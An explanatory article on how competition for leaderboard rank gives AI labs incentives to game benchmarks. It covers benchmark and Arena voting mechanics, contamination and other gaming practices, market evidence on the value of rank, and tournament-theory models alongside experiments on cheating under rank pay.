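# Rank competition among AI labs and the incentive to game benchmarks

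## Benchmarks, leaderboards and what counts as gaming

Rank competition among AI labs is the contest between companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic for places on leaderboards. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models, mostly by their benchmark scores but sometimes by users' votes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure what a model can do. Many of the ranked models are language models, programs that answer written requests with text or, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer.

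A lab may gain more from ranking above a rival than from the score itself. Economists call a contest whose prizes depend only on the order of finish a rank-order tournament. In their models, such contests encourage effort, but also gaming, risk-taking and attempts to hold rivals back. It is hard to judge whether AI labs behave this way without knowing how benchmark scores are produced and how many ways there are to raise them.

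### Fixed tests

Alder is an invented lab, and Ledger is an invented benchmark of 400 multiple-choice bookkeeping problems. Someone at Alder gives the problems to the lab's model one at a time. A script extracts the chosen letter from each reply and compares it with the answer key. The model gets 324 right, so its score is 81%, and the people who run Ledger put that number in a table with other models' scores.

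SWE-bench Verified, a well-known fixed test of programming, has 500 software problems that human annotators checked for clear wording and correct grading. Labs have not always run all 500. Epoch AI, an independent research group, records on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. It was fairly common for labs to leave out tasks that would not run reliably on their own machines.

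Scores also depend on the form of the answer. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI models each trained the same starting model into an assistant, then had three more days to improve it. One assistant fell 18 points on the study's summary measure of benchmark progress in the second round, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in the format that the scoring software could read. There is no settled way to run these tests. The US standards agency NIST sought comments on a draft set of practices in early 2026, and wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

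Even a perfectly run test has noise, the part of a score that comes from chance. Ledger's 400 problems are a sample of all the bookkeeping problems its makers might have written. For a model that would get 81% of all those problems right, the standard error on 400 is √(0.81 × 0.19 / 400), or about 2 percentage points, so a rival that scores 82% could easily be worse at bookkeeping. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) checked 14 real benchmarks for this problem and found that in 12 of them, the data could not separate the top model from at least one other.

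### Votes

Many requests have no single right answer, and the best-known leaderboard for those, Arena, relies on votes. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was later renamed LMArena and took its current name in January 2026.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how voting works on Arena. A visitor types a prompt and gets two answers side by side, labeled Model A and Model B. The site chooses the two models and hides their names until the visitor votes. The visitor may continue the conversation before picking a winner, calling a tie, or marking both answers as bad. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes that people cast after learning the names do not count toward the ranking.

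Simply averaging each model's wins would be unfair to one that happened to meet strong opponents, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Arena instead fits a statistical model called Bradley–Terry, which means choosing the set of ratings under which the votes that people actually cast were most probable. The gap between two ratings then fixes the share of votes that the higher model should win:

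$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A 50-point lead works out at about 57% of the votes, and a 100-point lead at 64%.

LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post that announced this method, counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. Until then the site's operators had used Elo, the chess rating system, which updates ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. That weighting makes more sense for a chess player who is still improving than for a model that does not change after release.

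A rating reflects voters' preferences, which depend on more than quality. Huang and colleagues ran a voting site modelled on Arena for their ten assistants. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner, and the assistant with the best score on AIME 2026, a set of competition mathematics problems, ranked eighth among voters. Arena estimates how much length and formatting influence votes and removes that effect from its ratings. It has applied this correction, called style control, by default since May 2025. In June 2026 it also launched a leaderboard for models that act as agents, which uses signals such as whether users download the files a model made, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

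Votes are also noisy. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names in March 2025 and got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena publishes a "rank spread" for every model, which is the range of places the model could hold given the uncertainty in all the ratings. But it also gives each model a single rank, with no ties, so one model is always listed first even when there are too few votes to determine which is best.

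### Where training for the test comes in

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes how benchmarks used to work. The data was split into a training set and a test set. People could use the training set however they liked, and their models were ranked on the test set. Because everyone trained on the same data, a higher score suggested a better method.

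Like most benchmarks for language models today, Ledger consists only of a test. Alder chooses its model's training data and does not have to disclose them. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the present confusion to developers choosing training data that they often keep private, while evaluation designers choose tests that they often publish. A high score may now come from a better method, more data, or data that happen to resemble the test.

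Labs train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. The one that Huang and colleagues used had not learned to end an answer. In post-training, the lab uses far less material to turn the base model into something people can use. It trains the model on examples of good answers, and often on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

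Preparing a model for a test takes little computing in post-training. With at most 1,000 hours on a single graphics chip, or the equivalent, the best of the ten assistants in the same study closed a median of 76% of the gap between the base model and the manufacturer's finished version across 12 benchmarks. The AI models doing the training were not given a target benchmark. A lab that has one can add a few thousand bookkeeping problems to the mix with little extra computing. Preparation can also begin in pretraining. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) mentions labs that included question-and-answer material at that stage, and labs that chose their mixture of pretraining text by testing which mixture did best on benchmarks.

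### From fair preparation to cheating

Capability is how good a model is at the work a benchmark is meant to represent. For Ledger, that work is bookkeeping. Gaming is any spending or choice that raises a score or rank without a matching rise in capability. Much of what this definition covers breaks no rule, although in everyday speech the word suggests cheating.

Suppose first that Alder hires accountants to write out how they reconcile real accounts, and trains its model on the result. The model's score on Ledger goes up, and it also does better work for a shopkeeper. This is what the test's makers hoped for, and it is not gaming.

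Alder could also generate 50,000 multiple-choice bookkeeping problems in Ledger's style, without copying any from Ledger, and train the model on them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues coined the term "training on the test task" for training on material that resembles a benchmark's format and subject but doesn't contain its questions. They say this is "not a malpractice" and assume that it is acceptable or at least unavoidable. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) adds that it is hard to detect and that benchmark rules often don't exclude it. The Max Planck essay compares it to cramming for an exam, which can let a worse student beat a better one who didn't prepare.

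A model trained on 50,000 multiple-choice bookkeeping problems has presumably learned some bookkeeping as well as how to pick between four options. Only the part of its gain that does not carry over to actual accounts is gaming, and the score alone does not show how large that part is.

Or Alder trains ten slightly different versions, runs them all on Ledger and publishes only the highest score. Choosing the best version is good practice, but every score has 2 points of noise, so the winner's lead is probably partly luck, and to that extent the published score overstates what the model can do. Arena's policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, similarly allows a lab to enter several private variants, which are versions it tests before release and whose scores it need not publish. Arena defends this practice by saying that it helps labs identify their best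 models.

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's own questions or answers in a model's training data. If Ledger's 400 problems and their key are in Alder's training set, the model can reproduce answers it couldn't work out. Researchers agree that this should never happen, and deliberately training on a test is the oldest recognised offence in the field. Zhang and colleagues list three ways it can happen unintentionally: a lab scrapes the web and picks up a published test, the test's makers built it from text that was already public, or a company stores the questions that outsiders typed into its model and later trains on them. Some test designers mark their files with a unique string of characters, called a canary string, so that labs can filter them out, but copies of the questions often circulate without it. Contamination that nobody chose is not gaming, but it becomes gaming if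 a lab finds the questions in its training data and leaves them there.

A lab can also give its agent the answers without any training. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents on command-line tasks, removed one company's agent because its program file contained encrypted solutions, and another because its developers had uploaded the test files with it. The second company said the upload was an accident. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* treats both cases as plain breaches.

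Finally, Alder might send the leaderboard one model and sell another. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena that was customised to please human voters. LMArena later said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" (quoted in Willison, 2025) and announced that it would tighten its rules. A lab that wants its score listed before public release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ.

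Labs would face these temptations even without rivals. If Alder's investors paid it a fixed sum for every point on Ledger, the lab would still have reason to drill its model on multiple-choice questions and to publish whichever version scored highest by luck. Suppose instead that they pay only for first place, and that the leader has 82% to Alder's 81%. Gaining two points would then earn Alder the entire prize, and any further points would earn it nothing. If the leader had 95%, even the first two points would earn nothing. Paying for rank could therefore lead a lab to game benchmarks more or less than paying for score would, depending on how the other labs score.

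## What a lab gains from ranking above a rival

A lab that ranks above its rivals might gain users, business contracts, investment, recruits and press attention. If it is part of a larger company, it might also gain standing there. Tournament theory applies to the extent that these rewards depend on rank. That dependence is hard to establish because the top model on a leaderboard is usually better than the one in thirtieth place and often comes from a better-known company. Its users may have chosen it for its quality or its maker's name without seeing the leaderboard.

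*SOTA or Luck?* found statistical ties at the top of most benchmarks, which would allow a cleaner test of whether customers respond to rank itself. If two models are equally good and cost the same, and the one that chance puts first then attracts more customers, those customers are responding to rank. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is less direct. Most of it compares leaderboard positions with usage or share prices, and other factors could explain the link between them.

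Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that labs routinely enter models on Arena that have no chance of coming first overall. In 2025, for example, OpenAI entered models that were clearly weaker than its flagship. The paper therefore assumes that labs compete for first place in many narrower contests, such as best model below a certain price. This would explain the entries, but it doesn't show how much any of those first places is worth.

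### Users

In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) compared Arena ratings with traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers send requests to hundreds of models. Between January 2025 and September 2026, models within 150 rating points of Arena's leader accounted for about 70% of the tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write). The true share could be higher, because the researchers could match only 213 of OpenRouter's 408 models to an Arena rating and counted the rest as more than 150 points behind.

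A gap of 150 points is large. By Arena's formula, a model that far behind the leader would win only about 30% of the votes between them. Hays and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the first-ranked model beat the 20th only 58% of the time, which implies a gap of about 56 points. At least 20 models were therefore within 150 points of the top, and the 70% figure doesn't show whether the first-ranked model got more use than the fifteenth.

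It also doesn't show that high ratings attract users, and Raman and colleagues make no causal claim. Good models would get both high ratings and heavy use even if no developer looked at Arena. OpenRouter also chooses the model automatically for some requests.

They also measured how widely use was spread, with a statistic that economists use to study market concentration. The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared market shares, and its inverse is the "effective number" of competitors:

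$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

If four models each have 25% of the market, the squares of their shares add up to 0.25 and the effective number is 4. If one model has 70% and three others have 10% each, the squares add up to 0.52 and the effective number is about 1.9, so the market is about as concentrated as one split evenly between two models. Squaring gives large shares most of the weight, so adding a hundred models that hardly anyone uses barely changes the result.

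From January 2025 to August 2026, the effective number of models grew by a factor of 2.4, and the effective number of developers by a factor of 2.7. At that rate, a market that began with the equivalent of four equal developers would have ended with nearly eleven. If one winner had taken all the use, the number would have stayed close to one. A lab apparently has to rank near the top to get much use on OpenRouter, but it doesn't have to be first. During roughly the same period, more developers scored close to Arena's leader.

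*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) gives estimates that are consistent with this. The closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which customers can use but not download, had 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 and 23% in July. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest-scoring models that July on the Intelligence Index, a combination of benchmarks run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The four labs' weekly token count almost tripled over those six months, but the market grew much faster.

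Usage also spread out among open-weight models, whose developers publish them for others to download and run. Two DeepSeek models had more than half of open-weight traffic in late 2024, according to *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's data. A year later, no single model had more than a quarter.

First place could still be valuable in such a market. The effective number doesn't show which model has which share, so the leader might have twice as many users as the runner-up even while the number rises. Smaller markets within it can also have clear winners that overall figures don't show. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) calculated the Herfindahl index for each type of work on OpenRouter. Programming, health and marketing were each about as concentrated as a market with two or three equal competitors, and translation was even more concentrated.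 This resembles the many narrow contests that Hays and colleagues assume. But the winners weren't always the top scorers, as the models people used for translation had the lowest average benchmark score of any category.

If users follow rank, a new leading model should take them from rival labs. Demirer and colleagues checked whether this happens by tracking use for about 20 days before and after several releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its older Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost as much use as the new model gained, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lost little. Gemini 2.0 Flash, released earlier that month, was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models, and its use grew without obviously taking users from other models.

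Twenty days may be too short to see customers change suppliers, and other events could have masked the effect. Over the whole of 2025, Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic for a time. Still, xAI's rise came with Grok Code Fast 1, which the company promoted as a fast and cheap coding model.

### Business contracts

OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately startups and app developers. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published an investigation into the use of Chinese open-weight models that scrutinized some larger American companies. The committees found that companies were adopting these models because they were inexpensive, customizable and competitive with leading American systems.

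Airbnb told the investigators that it runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help the company handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash said that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and that it had used 25 model families. A company that tests models on its own work has less need for a public ranking, although a ranking may influence which models it tests.

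Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Alibaba therefore earned no direct income from Airbnb's heavy use of its models, and a rise in use doesn't necessarily mean a lab has won a valuable contract.

The price differences are large enough to outweigh a small difference in rank. In July 2026, the Chinese lab Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was about five points below the best closed model on the Intelligence Index. According to figures Taboga cites, running the full index cost $712 with GLM-5.2 and $5,631 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Taboga also mentions Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

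Many customers don't buy the cheapest model that meets their needs. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark score, yet closed models had about three-quarters of OpenRouter's traffic in December 2025. The closed models may have been better in ways the benchmarks didn't measure, and customers may also have been paying for reputation, privacy or support. Taboga points out that banks, hospitals and public agencies often need a supplier they can hold legally responsible. A lab that accepts this responsibility can keep customers after a rival passes it on a leaderboard.

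Businesses can also use several models at once. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, the share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. For most of those firms, a single model still accounted for over 90% of use, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as a sign that the firms were trying out the others. Even these figures may overstate competition between labs, since nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI.

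Different firms choose different models, but each may have one main model and be slow to replace it. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model it had built into a larger system could take six months. If customers stay that long, a few weeks at the top of a ranking could bring a lab business that lasts well after it has lost its place, provided those customers looked at the ranking when they chose.

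### Investment

Share prices in July 2026 provide evidence that investors care about a lab's relative position. When the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3 that month, Zhipu's shares fell 35.1% between the close of trading on July 15 and July 17, and those of MiniMax, another Chinese lab, fell 17.1%. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model on the Intelligence Index. It lost that position when Kimi K3 came out, although its own capabilities had not changed.

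Taboga, who collected these figures, does not attribute the falls to the release. Companies were reporting earnings that week, investors were revaluing chipmakers, and fighting between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Even without those events, it would be hard to say what part rank played, because a capable new competitor can reduce Zhipu's future sales with or without a leaderboard. Investors may have used benchmark scores only to judge how serious a competitor Kimi K3 was.

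The losses were also uneven. Alibaba's shares fell by 0.7% and Tencent's by 1.3%, although both companies have large AI labs that publish open-weight models. Both also have many other businesses, so if relative position did affect share prices, it probably mattered most for companies that sell little besides their models.

Investors respond to costs as well. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, and the later Kimi K3 were both close to the best models of their time. DeepSeek had reported unusually low training costs, and investors concluded that AI companies might need fewer chips. The largest loss Taboga records after R1 was at the chipmaker Nvidia, whose shares fell 17%. Kimi K3 came with no claim of unusually low training costs and was priced closer to the leading American models.

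### Press attention, recruits and standing inside the company

There is much less evidence for the other benefits. Singh and colleagues wrote that Arena had "enormous sway" over the media, the AI industry and academic research. They pointed to press coverage of the site, but did not measure whether the model in first place gets more attention than the one in second. It probably does, since a change of leader is easy to report as news.

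These studies don't measure whether researchers prefer to join the top-ranked lab, or how rank affects decisions inside a company, where it could influence a team's budget, its bonuses or its manager's promotion. These internal rewards could matter a great deal for gaming, because the people who choose a model's training data might have good reason to care about leaderboards even if customers ignored them.

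Information about users and contracts is also incomplete. OpenRouter's figures leave out people who use a lab's own app, such as ChatGPT, and its token counts don't show a lab's profit.

### What would differ if labs were paid for their scores

Suppose investors pay Alder, the invented lab from the previous section, either $1 million for every point it scores on the Ledger benchmark or $10 million for first place and nothing otherwise.

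If they pay by the point, two extra points bring Alder $2 million. If they pay only for first place, two extra points are worth $10 million multiplied by the increase in Alder's chance of coming first, which depends on its rival's score. The table below assumes that Alder has one rival, that Alder would average 81% without gaming and 83% with it, and that each lab's published score has independent noise with a standard error of 2 points.

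| Rival's average score | Alder's chance of first place without gaming | With two extra points | Value of gaming under the $10 million prize | Value at $1 million per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | About $7,000 | $2 million |
| 82% | 36% | 64% | About $2.8 million | $2 million |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.7% | About $59,000 | $2 million |

If labs were rewarded only for ranking first, gaming a benchmark would be most tempting in a close race and almost worthless to a lab that was far ahead or far behind. If they were rewarded for absolute scores instead, the incentive to game would not depend on how close their rivals were.

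The OpenRouter results suggest that a lab may instead earn most of its reward by staying reasonably close to the leader. Every improvement by the leader would still raise the score the lab needed, but this would not strictly be a rank-order tournament, because the margin would count as well as the rank. Labs about to drop out of the leading group would be the most tempted to game benchmarks, including some with no hope of first place.

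## How the prize gap drives effort and gaming

How much a lab will spend on a higher score depends on the prize gap, the difference in reward between one rank and the next one down. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) shows how this gap affects effort when employees compete for a promotion. The same model fits two AI labs competing for first place on a leaderboard.

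### The two-player model

Alder, the invented lab, now has one rival, Birch, which is equally good at building models. Each lab decides how much to spend before it learns how its model will turn out. In Lazear and Rosen's notation, that spending determines an average output μ, and actual output q differs from the average by chance:

$$q = \mu + \varepsilon$$

A lab's expected score on the Ledger benchmark is μ. The noise ε has mean zero and standard deviation σ. It includes luck in the choice of questions and in training, since two training runs that cost the same may produce models of different quality. Reaching μ costs C(μ), and each extra point costs more than the last.

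The lab with the higher score gets W₁ and the other gets W₂, whatever the margin. Alder wins if its planned lead is larger than Birch's advantage in luck:

$$\mu_A - \mu_B > \varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A$$

Let G(x) be the probability that the difference in luck on the right is less than x. Alder's chance of winning, P, is then G(μ_A − μ_B), and its expected profit is

$$P\,W_1 + (1-P)\,W_2 - C(\mu_A) = W_2 + P\,(W_1 - W_2) - C(\mu_A)$$

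Suppose Alder considers aiming slightly higher. The extra cost per point is C′(μ_A), the marginal cost. The extra chance of winning per point is g(μ_A − μ_B), where g is the slope of G, or the probability density of the difference in luck. Alder should keep spending until the last bit of score costs as much as it brings in:

$$C'(\mu_A) = (W_1 - W_2)\,g(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

Birch faces the same condition with the labels reversed. Because the labs have the same costs, they choose the same μ in equilibrium. Neither has a planned lead, and the condition becomes

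$$C'(\mu) = (W_1 - W_2)\,g(0)$$

The marginal cost of effort therefore equals the prize gap times g(0), the density of the noise difference at zero. This density reflects how often luck alone would produce a near tie, which is when a little more effort decides the contest. If each lab's noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, g(0) is 1/(2σ√π). When σ is 5 points, g(0) is about 0.056, so a one-point lead raises a lab's chance of winning from 50% to about 55.6%.

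The labs settle at this level of spending only if luck matters enough. Lazear and Rosen point out that when luck matters too little, the contest has no pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning that for any pair of definite choices, at least one lab would gain by changing its own.

Only the gap between the prizes appears in the final equation. Alder gets at least W₂ whether it wins or loses, so it has no reason to work for that part of the money. If every lab on the leaderboard received another $100 million for taking part, more labs might enter, but Alder and Birch would spend the same on their scores.

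Lazear and Rosen used this result to explain executive pay. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, too suddenly for a change in skill to explain it. The salary makes more sense as a prize that motivates people while they are still in junior positions.

More noise weakens the incentive. If σ doubles to 10 points, g(0) halves, and a one-point lead raises the chance of winning to only 52.8%. The prizes must then be further apart to produce the same effort, as Lazear and Rosen (1979) explained in an earlier version of the paper. By the same reasoning, a leaderboard with few questions or few voters gives labs less reason to pursue a small improvement, whether real or gamed.

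### Setting the gap

An employer who controls the prizes can bring out exactly the effort that is worth its cost. Suppose each unit of output sells for V. Workers should keep improving until the next unit costs V to produce, so C′(μ) should equal V. A piece rate, which is a fixed payment for each unit, achieves this if the employer sets it at V. A tournament achieves it if the employer sets the gap at

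$$W_1 - W_2 = \frac{V}{g(0)}$$

When employers compete for workers, the average prize must also equal the average value of a worker's output, Vμ. The two prizes are then

$$W_1 = V\mu + \frac{V}{2g(0)}, \qquad W_2 = V\mu - \frac{V}{2g(0)}$$

The prizes work as if each worker were paid the value of an average worker's output, put V/(2g(0)) of it into a pot, and gambled on winning the whole pot. Workers break even on the gamble on average, but they all work harder to win it.

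This result assumes that workers care about their average pay and not about risk. It also assumes that employers compete for workers. If one employer set the gap too high, its workers would spend more on their skills than those skills were worth, and another employer could attract them by offering a smaller gap.

On AI leaderboards, the difference in reward between first and second place comes from separate decisions by customers, investors and journalists, and nobody adjusts it to match the value of a better model. It could easily be several times too large or too small.

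If a piece rate produces the same effort, employers need some other reason to reward rank. Lazear and Rosen suggested that rank may be easier to observe than output. A company might be able to tell which of two executives is better without being able to measure how good either one is. Similarly, Arena's voters can say which of two answers they prefer without scoring either one.

Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, offered another reason. In their model, each worker's output also includes a shock common to all workers. Suppose the makers of Ledger write a new set of problems that is unexpectedly hard, and every model loses 8 points. Investors who pay by the point would pay both labs less, although neither has done worse work. Investors who pay for first place would pay the same as before, because the gap between the two scores hasn't changed.

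But a comparison also exposes each lab to its rival's luck. If τ is the standard deviation of the common shock, a single score has a variance of σ² + τ², and the difference between two scores has a variance of 2σ². By this rough measure, the comparison is a less noisy guide to effort only if τ is larger than σ.

Green and Stokey proved a more general version for one employer and many workers who dislike risk. The best individual contracts are better for the employer than the best tournament when there is no common shock, but the tournament is better if the common shock varies enough. With enough workers, an employer who uses the best tournament without seeing the shock does as well as one who sees it and uses individual contracts.

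An experiment by Wu and Roe (2003) partly supports this. Participants were generally better off when paid against a fixed standard than when paid by rank, unless the common shocks were substantial. However, they seemed to make less effort in tournaments as the common shocks became more variable, although in theory a shock that cancels out should not affect effort.

### Adding gaming

Lazear and Rosen assumed that all output was valuable. To cover gaming, their model needs a second way to add points. Suppose both labs start with the same score, b, and each can add m points of capability and a points through gaming:

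$$\text{score} = b + m + a + \varepsilon$$

The leaderboard counts both types of point equally. Each lab therefore pushes both until their marginal costs equal the same amount:

$$C_m'(m) = C_a'(a) = (W_1 - W_2)\,g(0)$$

Suppose first place on Ledger is worth $60 million more than second place, and each lab's score has noise of 5 points. One more point is worth $60 million × 0.0564 at the margin, or about $3.4 million. If m points of real capability cost 0.5m² million dollars and a points of gaming cost 0.25a² million, their marginal costs are m and 0.5a million dollars per point. A lab that sets each marginal cost equal to $3.4 million adds about 3.4 real points and 6.8 gamed ones.

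Each lab spends about $5.7 million on capability and $11.5 million on gaming, for a total of about $17 million. Each lab's score rises by about 10 points, and each still wins half the time. Each would also have won half the time if neither had spent anything, but users would have missed out on 3.4 points of real improvement.

Neither lab can profitably stop gaming on its own. If Alder alone stopped, it would save $11.5 million, but its expected score would be 6.8 points below Birch's and its chance of winning would fall to about 17%. That would cost it about $20 million in expected prize money.

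The amounts change if the contest has a smaller prize gap, more noise or a clear favorite:

| Change to the example | Value of one more point | Real points per lab | Gamed points per lab | Spending per lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.4 million | 3.4 | 6.8 | $17 million |
| Prize gap of $30 million | $1.7 million | 1.7 | 3.4 | $4.3 million |
| Noise of 10 points per lab | $1.7 million | 1.7 | 3.4 | $4.3 million |
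| One lab starts 10 points ahead | $1.2 million | 1.2 | 2.5 | $2.3 million |

Both labs game the benchmark by the same amount even when one starts ahead, because an extra point raises the leader's chance of keeping first place by as much as it raises the other lab's chance of taking it.

In every case, the labs add two gamed points for each real one, because gaming is half as hard as real improvement in this example. A smaller prize gap reduces gaming and real improvement in the same proportion. Making gaming harder reduces only the gaming. If secret test questions made it four times as hard, each lab would still add 3.4 real points but only 1.7 gamed ones.

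If investors ignored rank and paid each lab $3.4 million per point, both labs would make the same choices as they do when competing for rank. Competition for rank leads to more gaming than payment by score only if it makes an extra point worth more to a lab.

Gaming also changes the best size for the prize gap. Suppose a point of capability is worth $3.4 million to users and a gamed point is worth nothing. The $60 million gap would be the best size if no lab gamed the benchmark. When labs do game it, each spends $17 million to produce improvements worth about $11.5 million.

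To find a better gap, let λ be the value of one more point to a lab, in millions of dollars. The lab adds λ real points and 2λ gamed ones, at a total cost of 1.5λ². The net benefit to society from each lab's spending is

$$3.4\lambda - 1.5\lambda^2$$

This is highest when λ is about 1.1, a third of its original value, which corresponds to a prize gap of $20 million. Each lab would then spend $1.9 million on improvements worth $3.8 million. Users would get 1.1 points of real improvement instead of 3.4. A larger gap would produce more real improvement, but also too much gaming.

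### Rewarding one task among several

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied the broader problem of paying people for only part of their job. They wanted to explain why employers often paid fixed wages, and why incentives inside firms seemed weak, even though economic theory recommended linking pay to performance.

Their explanation was that most workers have several tasks, and employers can measure some of them much better than others. High pay for a measured task draws workers' attention away from the rest. A school that pays teachers by test results, for example, may get less teaching of material the tests don't cover. If the neglected work matters enough, a fixed wage can be better, even when the measure is accurate and workers respond strongly to it.

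The case for a $20 million gap rests on similar reasoning, but Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument also covers the harm done when gaming takes effort away from improving capability. The worked example leaves this out because it treats the two costs as separate, so Alder's gaming wasted money without reducing its spending on capability. In practice, the engineers who write multiple-choice bookkeeping problems could have been working with accountants instead.

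Suppose the two activities compete for the same staff and computers, and that doing both adds 0.3ma million dollars to a lab's costs. The conditions for the best choice become

$$m + 0.3a = 3.4, \qquad 0.5a + 0.3m = 3.4$$

Each lab now adds about 1.7 points through real improvement and 5.8 through gaming. The prize gap and the noise are unchanged, but gaming has cut the real improvement in half.

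Test preparation and real improvement might also help each other. A lab that studies Ledger closely may discover that its model misunderstands depreciation, and fixing that would make the model a better bookkeeper. Preparing for the test would then reduce the effort needed for real improvement.

Ledger also doesn't test some things a shopkeeper would care about, such as whether the model notices a missing receipt. Alder could spend heavily on improving this without raising its score. Its other customers might reward the improvement, but a larger prize for ranking first on Ledger would make this work a lower priority for any staff who could work on raising the score instead.

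### Experiments on rank pay and cheating

*Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?* (Miller, Petrie and Segal, 2019) describes a field experiment in which a tournament prize raised work time and effort by more than 80% compared with no explicit financial incentive. A tournament with a lower prize had a similar effect on effort, and so did a piece rate. The increase fits Lazear and Rosen's model, but the similar effect of the lower prize fits it less well, because in that model a larger prize gap leads to more effort.

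Cheating is harder to study because people hide it, so several researchers have asked students to do a task and report their own results, then compared those reports with the students' actual results.

Dutcher, Glätzle-Rützler and Ryvkin (2016), in *Don't hate the player, hate the game*, found a large difference between rank pay and piece rates. Students spent five minutes adding sets of two-digit numbers, then graded their own worksheets. Fifty earned €0.30 for each correct answer they reported. Another 50 competed in pairs, in which the student who reported more correct answers earned €0.50 for each and the other earned €0.10. The researchers collected the worksheets only after everyone had left.

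Students on the piece rate claimed an average of 0.72 answers too many, while those in the contest claimed 5.04 too many. Nearly all of the extra cheating came from students who thought they were worse than average at the task. In the contest, these students overstated their results by 9.58 answers, compared with 0.85 for those who thought they were better than average. Contestants also lied more if they expected others to lie.

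The contest introduced a rival and also made a false answer more valuable. On the piece rate, one more answer always brought €0.30. In the contest, it could also move a student from the low rate to the high one, which was worth €8 to someone who reported 20 answers. Dutcher and colleagues included this effect in their model and predicted more lying because of it. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that people cheat more against rivals when the reward for a false answer is the same.

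In *Selection, Tournaments, and Dishonesty* (Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan, 2014), 119 students in Australia worked under both a piece rate and a tournament. Each student looked for pairs of numbers that added up to 10 in a set of 20 grids. The piece rate paid $1 per grid. In the tournament, the student who reported more solved grids than a randomly chosen partner earned $2 for each, and the other earned nothing. The share of students who overstated their results rose from 45% under the piece rate to 63% in the tournament, and the average overstatement rose from 3.29 grids to 4.22.

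Students lied more under the piece rate if they had already taken part in the tournament than if the piece rate came first. Competition may therefore have effects that outlast the contest, but this order effect also makes the basic comparison between the two systems harder to interpret.

Students in this experiment also solved fewer grids in the tournament, so lying seems to have replaced some of their effort, much as gaming crowded out capability in the example with shared staff. Dutcher and colleagues found no such drop in real output. They suggest that students may have felt justified in lying in Faravelli and colleagues' task, because half of the grids had no solution and they did not know which.

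Two other experiments found little or no overall effect. In *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, Cadsby, Song and Tapon had 158 Canadian students make words from jumbled letters over seven rounds. One group earned a piece rate of $0.40 per word. Another competed in a tournament, earning $3.60 in each round in which they finished at or above the 85th percentile. Students claimed an average of 1.52 words too many on the piece rate and 1.58 in the tournament. The experiment ran only one session per payment system, so something peculiar to one session could have hidden a difference, and one student did almost half of the cheating on the piece rate.

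A third group earned $3.60 for each round in which they reported at least nine words. They overclaimed by 4.34 words on average, far more than the students who competed with one another. Lazear and Rosen had pointed out that a fixed standard can produce the same effort as competition, but here it led to more cheating, perhaps because students with a target knew exactly how many words they needed, while those in the tournament had to guess what others would report. Students may also have felt worse about taking a bonus from a classmate than from the researchers.

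AI labs often know the score they have to beat. If Birch has published a score of 82% on Ledger, Alder can aim for 83%, at least until someone publishes a higher score. Contests between students who cannot see each other's results may therefore understate how tempted labs are to game benchmarks.

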